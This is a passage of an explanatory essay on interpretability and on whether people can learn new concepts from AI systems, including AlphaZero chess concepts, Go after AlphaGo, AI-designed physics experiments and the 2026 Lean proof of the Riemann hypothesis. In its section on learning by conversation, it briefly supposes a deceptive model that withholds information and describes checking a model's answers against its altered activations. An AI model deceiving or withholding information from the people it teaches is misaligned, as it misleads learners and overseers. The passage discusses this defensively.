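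Anthropic's evidence relies less on such judgments. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron made the model more likely to answer "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

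Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a description in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one from a sparse autoencoder. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. A second model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. The researchers accept that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

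Superposition may still occur elsewhere in a language model. Each neuron adds its output to the residual stream, a running total that carries information between layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to share space in that stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. It is also unclear how much of this applies to the strongest models, because their developers don't publish the designs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes this point but expects at least some of the methods to transfer.

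### Clear parts, but more of them

Even if every neuron is clear, a person may have to understand a great many at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word). For each token, the researchers kept the most active neurons and switched off the rest, allowing the model's prediction error to rise by 2.9%, the figure Tigges and colleagues reported for their model.

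| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to predict each token. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rises about 20-fold. At a minute per neuron, a person would need about 230 hours to read the neurons the smallest model uses to predict one token, and almost 4,800 hours, or more than two working years, for the largest.

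Nobody would read a model this way. The same neurons appear repeatedly, and people could learn to treat groups of them as a single item, as chess masters do with pieces. The measurements also show only how many neurons the model needs, not whether they are clear. But together with Cammarata's findings, they suggest that as language models grow, their parts stay about as clear while the whole gets harder to understand. Olah's graph has only one vertical axis, so it can't show both the clarity of the parts and the clarity of the whole.

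### Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

Most of the neurons that researchers have labelled stand for things people already have words for. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has a possible explanation, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. He proposes that only a small part of the detail in most systems affects things far away, that human concepts describe this part, and that many kinds of mind, including AI systems, will arrive at roughly the same concepts.

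A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. To predict how hard it pushes on a distant piston, you only need their number, their total energy and the volume, because collisions quickly scramble everything else, including where each molecule is. Mach thought people look for economical concepts because their minds are limited. In Wentworth's account, some summaries are much better than others because of how the world works, so an AI system with far more memory would still have a reason to use temperature.

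There is some evidence that different systems converge on similar concepts. Olah and his colleagues found the same features, and some of the same circuits, in different vision networks. *How are linear representations learned?* reports that concepts become more cleanly separated at later stages of a macaque monkey's visual system, much as they do in artificial networks. The stronger "Platonic representation hypothesis" is that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) says the extent of convergence is unclear, but that most results suggest some convergence, at least sometimes, between models trained for similar tasks. Language models are a weak test of whether other minds would converge on human concepts, because they learn from text that people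 wrote.

An experiment with images shows that networks can agree with one another but not with people. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT altered photographs so slightly that people saw no real difference, but a network put them in the wrong category, labelling a dog as a cat, for example. They then trained a new network only on the altered pictures, with these wrong categories as labels. The new network still did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The altered pictures must therefore contain faint patterns that really are associated with cats, and networks of different designs detect them. These patterns are useful and alien, but the networks that used them were weaker than people at understanding images, whereas Olah's graph shows alien concepts appearing only beyond human level.

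Wentworth could reply that the networks had learned from still photographs, while people grow up in a moving, three-dimensional world. *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates the problem with this kind of reply by imagining two otherwise identical systems that explore the same world, one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white one. Only the first forms the concept "blue". Few people would count this against the hypothesis, since the second system never had the chance to see blue. But if every difference in data, senses and goals is an acceptable excuse, the hypothesis predicts very little about systems that differ from us in all three. Wentworth himself makes an exception for AI systems with enough hardware to use abstractions too large to fit in a human brain.

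Even people don't all use the same concepts. Traditional navigators in the Pacific keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island, besides the ones they are sailing between, and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency port, although it sometimes didn't exist. Other researchers eventually worked out the system, helped by being able to talk to the navigators.

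### Alien, or familiar but hard to find

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, raised a separate problem in his review of Hubinger's post. A network may use concepts that are easy to understand but hard to recover from its neurons. Likewise, neuroscientists still can't read most everyday concepts from the wiring of people's brains.

A concept can therefore be difficult in two ways. If it is familiar but hidden, like the cat in the two-neuron example, researchers need better tools to find it, but they can then call it "cat" and nobody has to learn a new concept. If it is unfamiliar, like some of the chess program AlphaZero's concepts, researchers may know exactly which neurons carry it and still need examples, practice and perhaps a new notation before they can use it.

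Nearly all the progress of 2026 has been on hidden concepts. Cammarata and Anthropic have shown that researchers can give familiar names to many more neurons than they had thought. Their work is weaker evidence that the names are exactly right. Someone who labelled the entropy neuron "temperature" would predict its activity correctly most of the time, and the label would easily pass a test against random text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen partly by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the task. The descriptions were clearly useful, but some of the shortfall may come from what they left out about the neurons' behaviour. Alien concepts could be among those omissions, or in the few per cent of neurons that Cammarata doesn't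 yet understand.

To test the right-hand end of Olah's graph, researchers would have to measure how long people take to learn the concepts of increasingly strong models. Zimmermann's participants had no chance to learn, because each of them saw a given unit only once. One viewing is enough to recognise a dog's head, but a student would learn little about schemes in algebraic geometry from a single example.

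## Have people learned new concepts from AI systems?

Four chess grandmasters had a better chance to learn than Zimmermann's participants did. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether AlphaZero had ideas that human players lacked, and whether the best players could learn them. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

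### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network, which proposes moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. The search selects one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains this choice, and that the concept is a direction in the network's activations. They therefore looked for a direction along which positions in the selected line score higher than those in a rejected one.

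Suppose the network had a layer of three neurons. A position in the preferred line produces the activations 2, 5 and 1, and the matching position in the rejected line produces 2, 3 and 4. A direction that counts only the second neuron scores 5 for the preferred line and 3 for the rejected one, so it passes the test. The real layer has 16,384 activations, and a great many directions would pass. The researchers narrowed them down by comparing the preferred line with several rejected ones and favouring directions that used few neurons.

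The researchers used positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, to avoid ideas that every player knows. Many of the resulting directions were still useless or familiar, so the researchers applied two filters.

- *Can another program learn it?* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
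- *Is it new?* They tried to rebuild each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's own games, and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survive. But the second filter shows only that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits human games. A grandmaster might know the idea and avoid it because it looks unsound.

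### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in 2024. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first looked for the best move without help. Then they studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or explained the concepts in words.

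| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of how much luck could shift an average) of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts once, eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still bigger than luck would usually produce, but by a much smaller margin.

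One concept, as far as the researchers could describe it, involves improving your own pieces while provoking small weaknesses in the opponent's position. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, so that Black pushes a pawn to drive it away, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's move exposes Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles at first and two of the four new ones afterwards.

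Another concept is to prefer space on the board to extra pieces. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before being taught the concept, but missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues say the grandmaster had probably not learned the concept.

The study had no control group, such as players who studied AlphaZero's lines in randomly chosen positions. The researchers made this comparison with the student program, which learned more from a concept's positions than from random ones, but not with people. The grandmasters may therefore have learned something more general than the concepts, such as to look harder for moves that break the usual rules. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think it is less likely with players who look for surprising moves all the time. The scoring could also have missed some learning, because the players often mentioned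 AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose another.

None of the concepts has a name. The researchers warn that describing a new concept in ordinary words makes it sound like an old one, and they admit that it isn't obvious what some of the positions have in common. A grandmaster who has absorbed one of AlphaZero's concepts would mostly have to teach it by showing more positions, whereas Dyson could give other physicists rules for drawing Feynman's diagrams.

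### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have been learning from machines for ten years, and thousands of their games are on record. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players had learned from childhood to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line, and some spectators thought the operator had made a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, says that people now regard the move as reasonable.

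Silver is not a neutral judge, but the games support his claim. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a later superhuman program, to estimate the chance of winning after each player's move and after KataGo's own choice. If the estimate is 55% after KataGo's move and 52% after the player's, the player's move scores 97 out of 100. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) points out that the program has to be stronger than the players, because one of equal strength could not detect the improvement.

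Move quality had changed little for 66 years, and then rose sharply. Most moves improved by about 0.6 points, which adds up because a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. The first move to depart from a known sequence improved by about 1.1 points. Such moves had been 0.6 points worse than others on average before AlphaGo, and were only 0.1 points worse afterwards.

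The players could have improved by learning ideas or by memorising the computer's moves. Professionals could memorise the most common openings, though not a reply to everything, since there are 94 quadrillion possible games within the first seven moves alone, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. Shin and colleagues therefore removed all the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the rest had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and by move 21 about 99% of games have left every recorded sequence. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would not help. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 computer moves to the records, as if programs had played them before 2016. If players had merely been copying programs, many of their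 moves would no longer have counted as new, but the trend hardly changed.

These results are hard to explain by copying alone, though the first check would have missed a player who remembered a program's second choice. Professionals certainly copy some things. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many generations, then dropped some in favor of its own variations. Silver says professionals now study those variations.

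Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for a change in style instead. They measured "tension", or how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. When tension is high, a player can't deal with each area separately, because one move can change the prospects of several groups of stones. Professional games from 2016 onwards have more tension than those from 2000 to 2015, and almost as much as those of Leela Zero, a superhuman program. But professionals have not picked up the more visible habits of tournament programs, such as playing further from the previous move. Together, these findings suggest that professionals learned something about coordinating the whole board.

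AlphaGo can't fully explain the rise in tension, which began after 2008, when Go programs were still weaker than professionals. High tension isn't in itself a sign of skill, since beginners' games are also tense because they start fights and leave them unresolved. Professionals still make more mistakes as fights accumulate, while the error rates of tournament programs seem to stay low. Professionals apparently learned to enter complicated positions before they learned to play them well.

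Cerioli and colleagues also cite earlier research in which players converged on fewer patterns after AI arrived. Players can leave the old sequences earlier and still converge if many of them switch to the same new ones.

### Experiments that physicists had to decipher

LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, sends laser light along two arms four kilometres long and measures changes in their length smaller than a proton. Physicists spent decades refining the design. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a program called Urania to look for better designs (*Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025).

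The team started with a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. Even the three-by-three version has up to 187 adjustable numbers. A mirror set to let all the light through has no effect, so one grid contains a vast number of layouts, including LIGO's. Urania tried thousands of starting points and adjusted the numbers to make a simulated detector more sensitive. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found at least 50 layouts that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the current detectors, even after the team had tuned Voyager for the same task. At their best frequencies, the leading designs were two to five times as sensitive as Voyager.

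Urania is an optimiser, not a neural network trained on examples. It has no internal concepts to extract, so the physicists had to work out the ideas from its designs. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari said the first results looked like "alien things", with no sense of symmetry or beauty. The team removed every part that made little difference to the sensitivity, then simplified the most promising designs by hand.

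Even so, they needed months to understand a design that circulates the light in an extra three-kilometre ring. They concluded that it probably uses a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Thousands of people had worked on LIGO without using the idea. Another design, for detecting exploding stars, bounces light between mirrors that weigh only ten grams, so the light can push them. This makes the signal about a thousand times stronger and adds only a little noise. Physicists already knew the underlying effect, called an optical spring, but Krenn and colleagues consider this version a new generalisation of it.

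They explained three of the designs in detail and put the whole collection in a public "zoo", hoping others would find more ideas there. They had to simplify one of the three, a detector for studying the aftermath of neutron star mergers, before they could explain it, and the simpler version is only half as sensitive as the original. A team building a real detector might well prefer the original, even though nobody fully understands it.

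Smaller experiments have been easier to decipher. Entanglement swapping links two particles of light that have never interacted, and the standard method dates from 1993. A student of Krenn's used a program called PyTheus to look for a better method, and the result was so unfamiliar that Krenn was convinced it was wrong. It was simpler than the standard method and drew on a separate area of optics. The group proved mathematically that it should work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that it did.

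The form of a program's answer strongly affects how quickly people understand it. According to Scientific American, Krenn's group needed days or even weeks to understand the output of his early program MELVIN, but can follow that of its successor THESEUS almost immediately. Krenn also says that once they understood one of MELVIN's solutions, they could generalise it at once. This is good evidence that they had learned an idea, because copying the design would have given them only a single experiment.

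Some useful results from AI don't teach people a new idea. Kyle Cranmer and his collaborators used machine learning to find a formula for the density of clumps of dark matter that fits the data better than the one people had devised. But Cranmer told Quanta Magazine that the formula is "lacking the story about how you get there", so astronomers can use it but don't know why it works.

In the same 2025 article, the quantum physicist Aephraim Steinberg said that AI had yet to invent new concepts, though he thought this might soon change. The experiments above mostly fit his description. In each case, physicists eventually explained the design with existing ideas, used where nobody had thought to use them. The grandmasters similarly said that AlphaZero's concepts combine familiar principles in unfamiliar ways. People may learn such combinations more easily than wholly new ideas because they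 already know the parts. Researchers may also recognise novelty only when they can explain it in old terms.

### Words that only models understand

If a concept has no name, people can invent one. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers left the rest of the model unchanged and adjusted the numbers for each new word, using example questions that asked for "a [new word] answer" and replies that showed the concept.

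One new word stood for single-sentence answers. Gemma normally answered the test questions in about 43 sentences, but with the new word its answers were nearly as short as the training examples, which averaged 1.2 sentences. Across seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, the new words moved the model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the examples.

The researchers could then ask Gemma what a new word meant. Its description of the word that made it give wrong answers included the phrase "a digital shrug". To test whether the descriptions were accurate, the researchers put each one into the prompt in place of the word and checked whether the model behaved in the same way. On average, the descriptions produced 83% of the change in behavior that the words did, though only 32% for a word that made the model say "like" more often. The first synonym that Gemma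 suggested for a word produced an average of only 25%.

Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word included "lack". A person who heard "give me a lack answer" would not know what to do, but the word cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been exposed to the new word, from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Both models come from Google, so the shared meaning might come from how the company trained them.

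The explanation "lack" passed the researchers' check reasonably well but would tell a person nothing, so a test on models can't establish that people can use an explanation. People also already have most of the concepts in the experiment, such as brevity. An exception was the concept of an answer that a stronger model would be more likely to give, which has no ordinary word. The experiments showed that a word can convey even this concept to Gemma, but didn't test whether people could learn it.

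### Learning by conversation

The grandmasters could look at AlphaZero's lines, but they couldn't ask why their own move was worse. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models teach people through conversation. The model would track what the learner knows, offer help without waiting for a question, and adjust its explanations. In their example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk would detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It would name the new idea, using a label such as "super_chess_37", and set puzzles just beyond what the player could solve alone.

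The proposed chess tutor is hypothetical, but a tutor that adapts to each learner could avoid the expertise reversal effect, in which help meant for beginners hinders experts.

Kim and colleagues warn that the approach depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could withhold information, so they think directly inspecting a model's internals may be better for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two methods by questioning a model while altering its activations and checking whether its answers match those changes. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with evidence it did not control.

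The risk is smaller if the aim is to learn chess rather than to understand the model itself. A player can test an idea on new positions and drop it if it loses games, without having to trust the model. A student would have much less protection in a field where mistakes take years to show.

The method would also be hard to test. Every conversation would be different, so researchers could not easily repeat an experiment or isolate what helped. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of some human learners, but machine-only synonyms are a good reason to be careful.

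### Has anyone below expert level gained?

Every learner in these studies was a specialist. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because they suspected that only top players could learn chess concepts beyond current human knowledge, and they say that other players might need to be taught differently. Shin and colleagues studied only professionals. The physicists who deciphered the detector designs included people who had worked on LIGO for years.

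Amateurs have learned a lot from chess and Go programs, but mostly things that stronger players already knew. The best reason to expect them to learn newer ideas is that people can now teach each other new ideas in Go without AlphaGo. Once professionals play a new corner sequence, a teacher can show it to a club player, who needn't know where it came from. Other mathematicians learned Grothendieck's work on cohomology in a similar way, through textbooks.

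A club player may not gain much from such a concept. Simple oversights decide most amateur chess games, so a subtle idea about provoking a pawn move would rarely affect the result, and the time might be better spent learning to avoid blunders. The break-even calculation from the beginning is therefore less favorable to weaker players, who need more effort to learn the concept and have fewer occasions to use it. Ordinary practitioners in science are more likely to benefit, because they can use the finished product. A laboratory that needs entangled light can build the simpler experiment from its published plan, without repeating the analysis that convinced Krenn it would work.

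A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could take a few hundred club players, randomly assign half to study positions that share one of AlphaZero's concepts, and give the other half AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. Both groups would then try the same new puzzles. The positions from the grandmasters' study are already public, and this design would add the control group that study lacked.

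## Can mathematicians absorb the AI-written proofs of 2026?

AI systems now write out complete mathematical arguments, whereas a chess program can show players a good move but leaves them to guess the idea behind it. A proof assistant can confirm these arguments before anyone understands them, so mathematicians may know that a theorem is true long before they know why. The most famous case began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude.

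Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. For a million, it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis limits the error to not much more than the square root of x, which at a million means an error below 550. Formally, the hypothesis is that every complex number at which the zeta function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalized hypothesis, which gives similar control over the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on.

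### True, but nobody knew why

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper. His attempts to get a readable text out of Claude came to about 60,000 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* had reported more than 250,000 pages, which he thought it would be inappropriate to post. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he admitted three days later that this number was a joke.

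On 21 November, the day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and its library mathlib announced that they had full confidence in the proof. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the checks established that the code states the actual hypothesis and proves it without changing a definition or exploiting a loophole in the software. Several independently written checking programs agreed.

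None of this explained how the proof worked. Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", as quoted by McBurnett (2026) in *After the heroes*. Alpöge acknowledged that he had not mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

### How the argument works

The proof extends a nineteenth-century method of Pafnuty Chebyshev, who limited the number of primes by comparing the size of a whole number with what divides it. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20. To calculate this, you multiply the numbers from 11 to 20 and divide by the product of the numbers from 1 to 10. Every prime between 10 and 20 appears in the first product, and nothing in the second can cancel it, so all these primes divide 184,756. Six of them would multiply to more than a million, which is too big. There are therefore at most five primes between 10 and 20, and you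 can know this without looking for any of them. (There are four.)

Alpöge and Claude replaced the single whole number with large families of modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions that number theorists use to study whole numbers. An operation called a theta lift turns one form into another. Each lift in a chain adds to the divisibility, so a longer chain gives a tighter limit on the primes, but the errors grow faster than the gain. The best compromise is a chain of about √x lifts, which is just enough to give the limit the Riemann hypothesis requires.

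Bartosz Naskręcki mapped the whole argument in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* and divides it into three steps:

1. *Arithmetic.* The chains of lifts put a ceiling on a weighted count of primes. The ceiling holds throughout certain stretches of numbers, and there are such stretches as far out as you like.
2. *Analysis.* A zero with a real part above 1/2 would be incompatible with that ceiling, so there is none.
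3. *Reflection.* The relevant zeros are arranged symmetrically around 1/2, so there are none below it either.

The second and third steps use methods that number theorists already understood well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which draws on several of the most technical parts of modern number theory.

### Seventeen million lines become 76,000

At a minute per line, one person would need about 290,000 hours to read the original code, or more than three careers of 80,000 hours. Volunteers quickly tried to shrink it and found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code (Jay, 2026, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*). The rest builds the tools for that argument, many of which are established theories that Lean's library had never included. Automatically deleting unused code removed at most about 8%, and the volunteers could not get even that version to compile.

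On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a complete rewrite, again made with Claude, in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, which would take the same reader around 1,270 hours. The edition written for human readers is easier to understand but about four times as long, at about 300,000 lines, and comes with a guide.

Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to just under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this relies on Alpöge's joke figure of 250,000 pages for the original. If the original is 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Both estimates are rough, because Sernau's team packed its code more tightly.

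Some of the cut of more than 99% is probably the kind of simplification Hilbert had in mind, since deleting unused code had achieved so little. But some of it may just be the removal of padding, which is useful but doesn't require a better concept. Alpöge had said, half-jokingly, that he made the original as long as he could and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

Other mathematicians have tried to explain the proof in words. McBurnett lists several attempts from the first ten days. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page guide to the original proof, then published a 45-page outline of the shortened one. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University used Claude to draft a 73-page account that states exactly which steps it takes on trust.

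*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which Olga Holtz published on 2 December, gives a short derivation that needs only an average of a certain sum over primes, taken at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. It leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. People now have a short version of the steps that were already the easiest to follow, but still don't have one for the hardest.

By 1 December, people could at least lecture on the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre that day to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it.

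### Does the proof contain a new abstraction?

Many mathematicians had expected that a solution would need new ideas. In March 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said this was partly why they valued the problem so highly. He was fairly sure that a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

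Nobody has yet identified a new type of mathematics in the Riemann proof, according to *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* by the neuroscientist Tony Zador. He used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. Two of the proofs came from work with AI and three from people, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof was the broadest, with steps spread over the equivalent of 12 fields. In 29% of cases where one step used another, the two belonged to different fields. Zador compares the proof's approach to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could.

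Zador's figures support the claim about breadth better than the claim about novelty. He stresses that he is not a mathematician, and he sorted the steps automatically, using the names of files and results. Much of the code rebuilds known theories that Lean's library lacked, so the number of fields partly reflects those gaps. He also counts a link between two fields that every number theorist knows the same as a new link, which is the kind Tao was hoping for.

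The comparison with Deep Blue also leaves out Alpöge's role. Nearly all of the hundreds of results OpenAI had released in October came from a simple prompt. Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge instead used his own expertise to guide Claude through repeated attempts, although he says Claude left him behind near the end.

Alpöge thinks the proof contains new ideas, and his best example is the chain of lifts. In the late 1960s Sergei Stepanov found a simple proof of a related theorem using functions that are zero several times over at the same point, as (x − 1)³ is at x = 1. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Alpöge says that each theta lift provides such a counterpart, and that Claude suggested using about √x of them. Theta lifts are decades old, so this looks like a new use for an existing tool, much like the physicists' detector designs and AlphaZero's chess concepts.

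An abstraction should also work on more than one problem. Within ten days, the AI company Axiom had extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for families of number systems. Its result depends on three published theorems that Axiom has not yet formalised. The extension is good evidence that the method is general, but weaker evidence that people have learned it. By contrast, Krenn's group could generalise one of MELVIN's optical experiments as soon as they understood it, and Go professionals now play well in positions they never saw AlphaGo play. McBurnett's list includes nothing similar for the Riemann proof, but it covers only ten days.

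Alpöge expects the real abstraction to come later. In remarks that McBurnett quotes, he says mathematicians still lack the right concepts and that any real difficulty means "our setup is just dumb at the moment". Something like this happened with fifth-degree equations, where the idea of a group came after Abel's proof and explained the result better than the proof did. Alpöge has since announced a new framework that he says proves the abc conjecture and much else, but nobody else has seen it, so it can't yet make anything simpler.

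### Tao's five stages

In the summer of 2026, before the Riemann proof, Tao (2026) described in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* what happens when proofs arrive faster than people can absorb them. He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible, then adds the requirements it leaves out. Solutions can be wrong, so somebody has to verify them. A verified proof may be incomprehensible, so somebody has to explain it clearly. A clear explanation achieves little until other mathematicians digest the result, accept it and use it in their own work. Finally, the result has to become part of the subject's standard theory.

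| Stage | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Generate a proof | Finished on 16 November |
| Verify it | Finished by 21 November |
| Explain it clearly | Outlines and long AI-drafted guides exist |
| Digest and accept it | Mathematicians accept that it is correct, but few have digested it |
| Canonicalize it | Hardly begun |

In the last stage, canonicalization, mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, connect it to neighbouring results and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". The result then goes into textbooks and the standard toolkit. Tao thinks this stage is the slowest, because it requires broad agreement, and the one AI tools can speed up least. He also considers it the most valuable. Many applications become possible only afterwards, and AI systems learned their mathematics from theories people had canonicalized.

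Sernau's rewrite suggests that AI can speed up part of this stage, since the second version of the proof took days instead of years. But a shorter proof doesn't necessarily use the best definitions. To find those, mathematicians have to try definitions on other problems and teach them to students, as they did over several decades with Grothendieck's framework for cohomology.

Tao predicts that proofs will pile up before every stage. A public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already contained dozens of AI-generated solutions, many of which no expert had volunteered to check. The Riemann proof attracted volunteers within hours because it is famous. By Olah and Carter's calculation, a good explanation of it is well worth the effort because so many people want to read one. An obscure result with ten potential readers may never get an explanation.

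To counter this, Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining, refereeing and canonicalizing. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

### Easy to read and hard to learn from

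AI systems could help with the third stage by writing better explanations, and Tao expects them to improve considerably. He says that at present they write with almost flawless spelling and grammar but often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones.

He also warns that a text can be too polished. When people write up a proof, the parts they struggled with usually leave traces, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph the author has obviously rewritten several times. Readers can use these traces to see where to slow down. The text becomes "easy to read and hard to learn from" if an AI system removes them along with the typos, because the hard steps then look as easy as the routine ones.

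Tao's example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which Tao covered with frustrated notes as a young man. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and eventually he sought them out. But Tao is one of the most gifted mathematicians alive, so his experience may not be typical, and readers who gave up on Bourgain are less likely to write about theirs. Thurston thought his own difficult papers had helped drive people out of a subject.

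A writer can also mark the hard parts deliberately. Naskręcki's map has a note on where the difficulty lies, and Adriazola's list of unproved steps shows readers where to be careful. Both probably help a newcomer more than awkward prose would, if the person or AI system writing the explanation knows which steps are hard.

### What is a proof for?

In September 2026, 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They agreed that AI could solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They think this harms mathematics because solving a problem was only ever a stand-in for the real goal, understanding.

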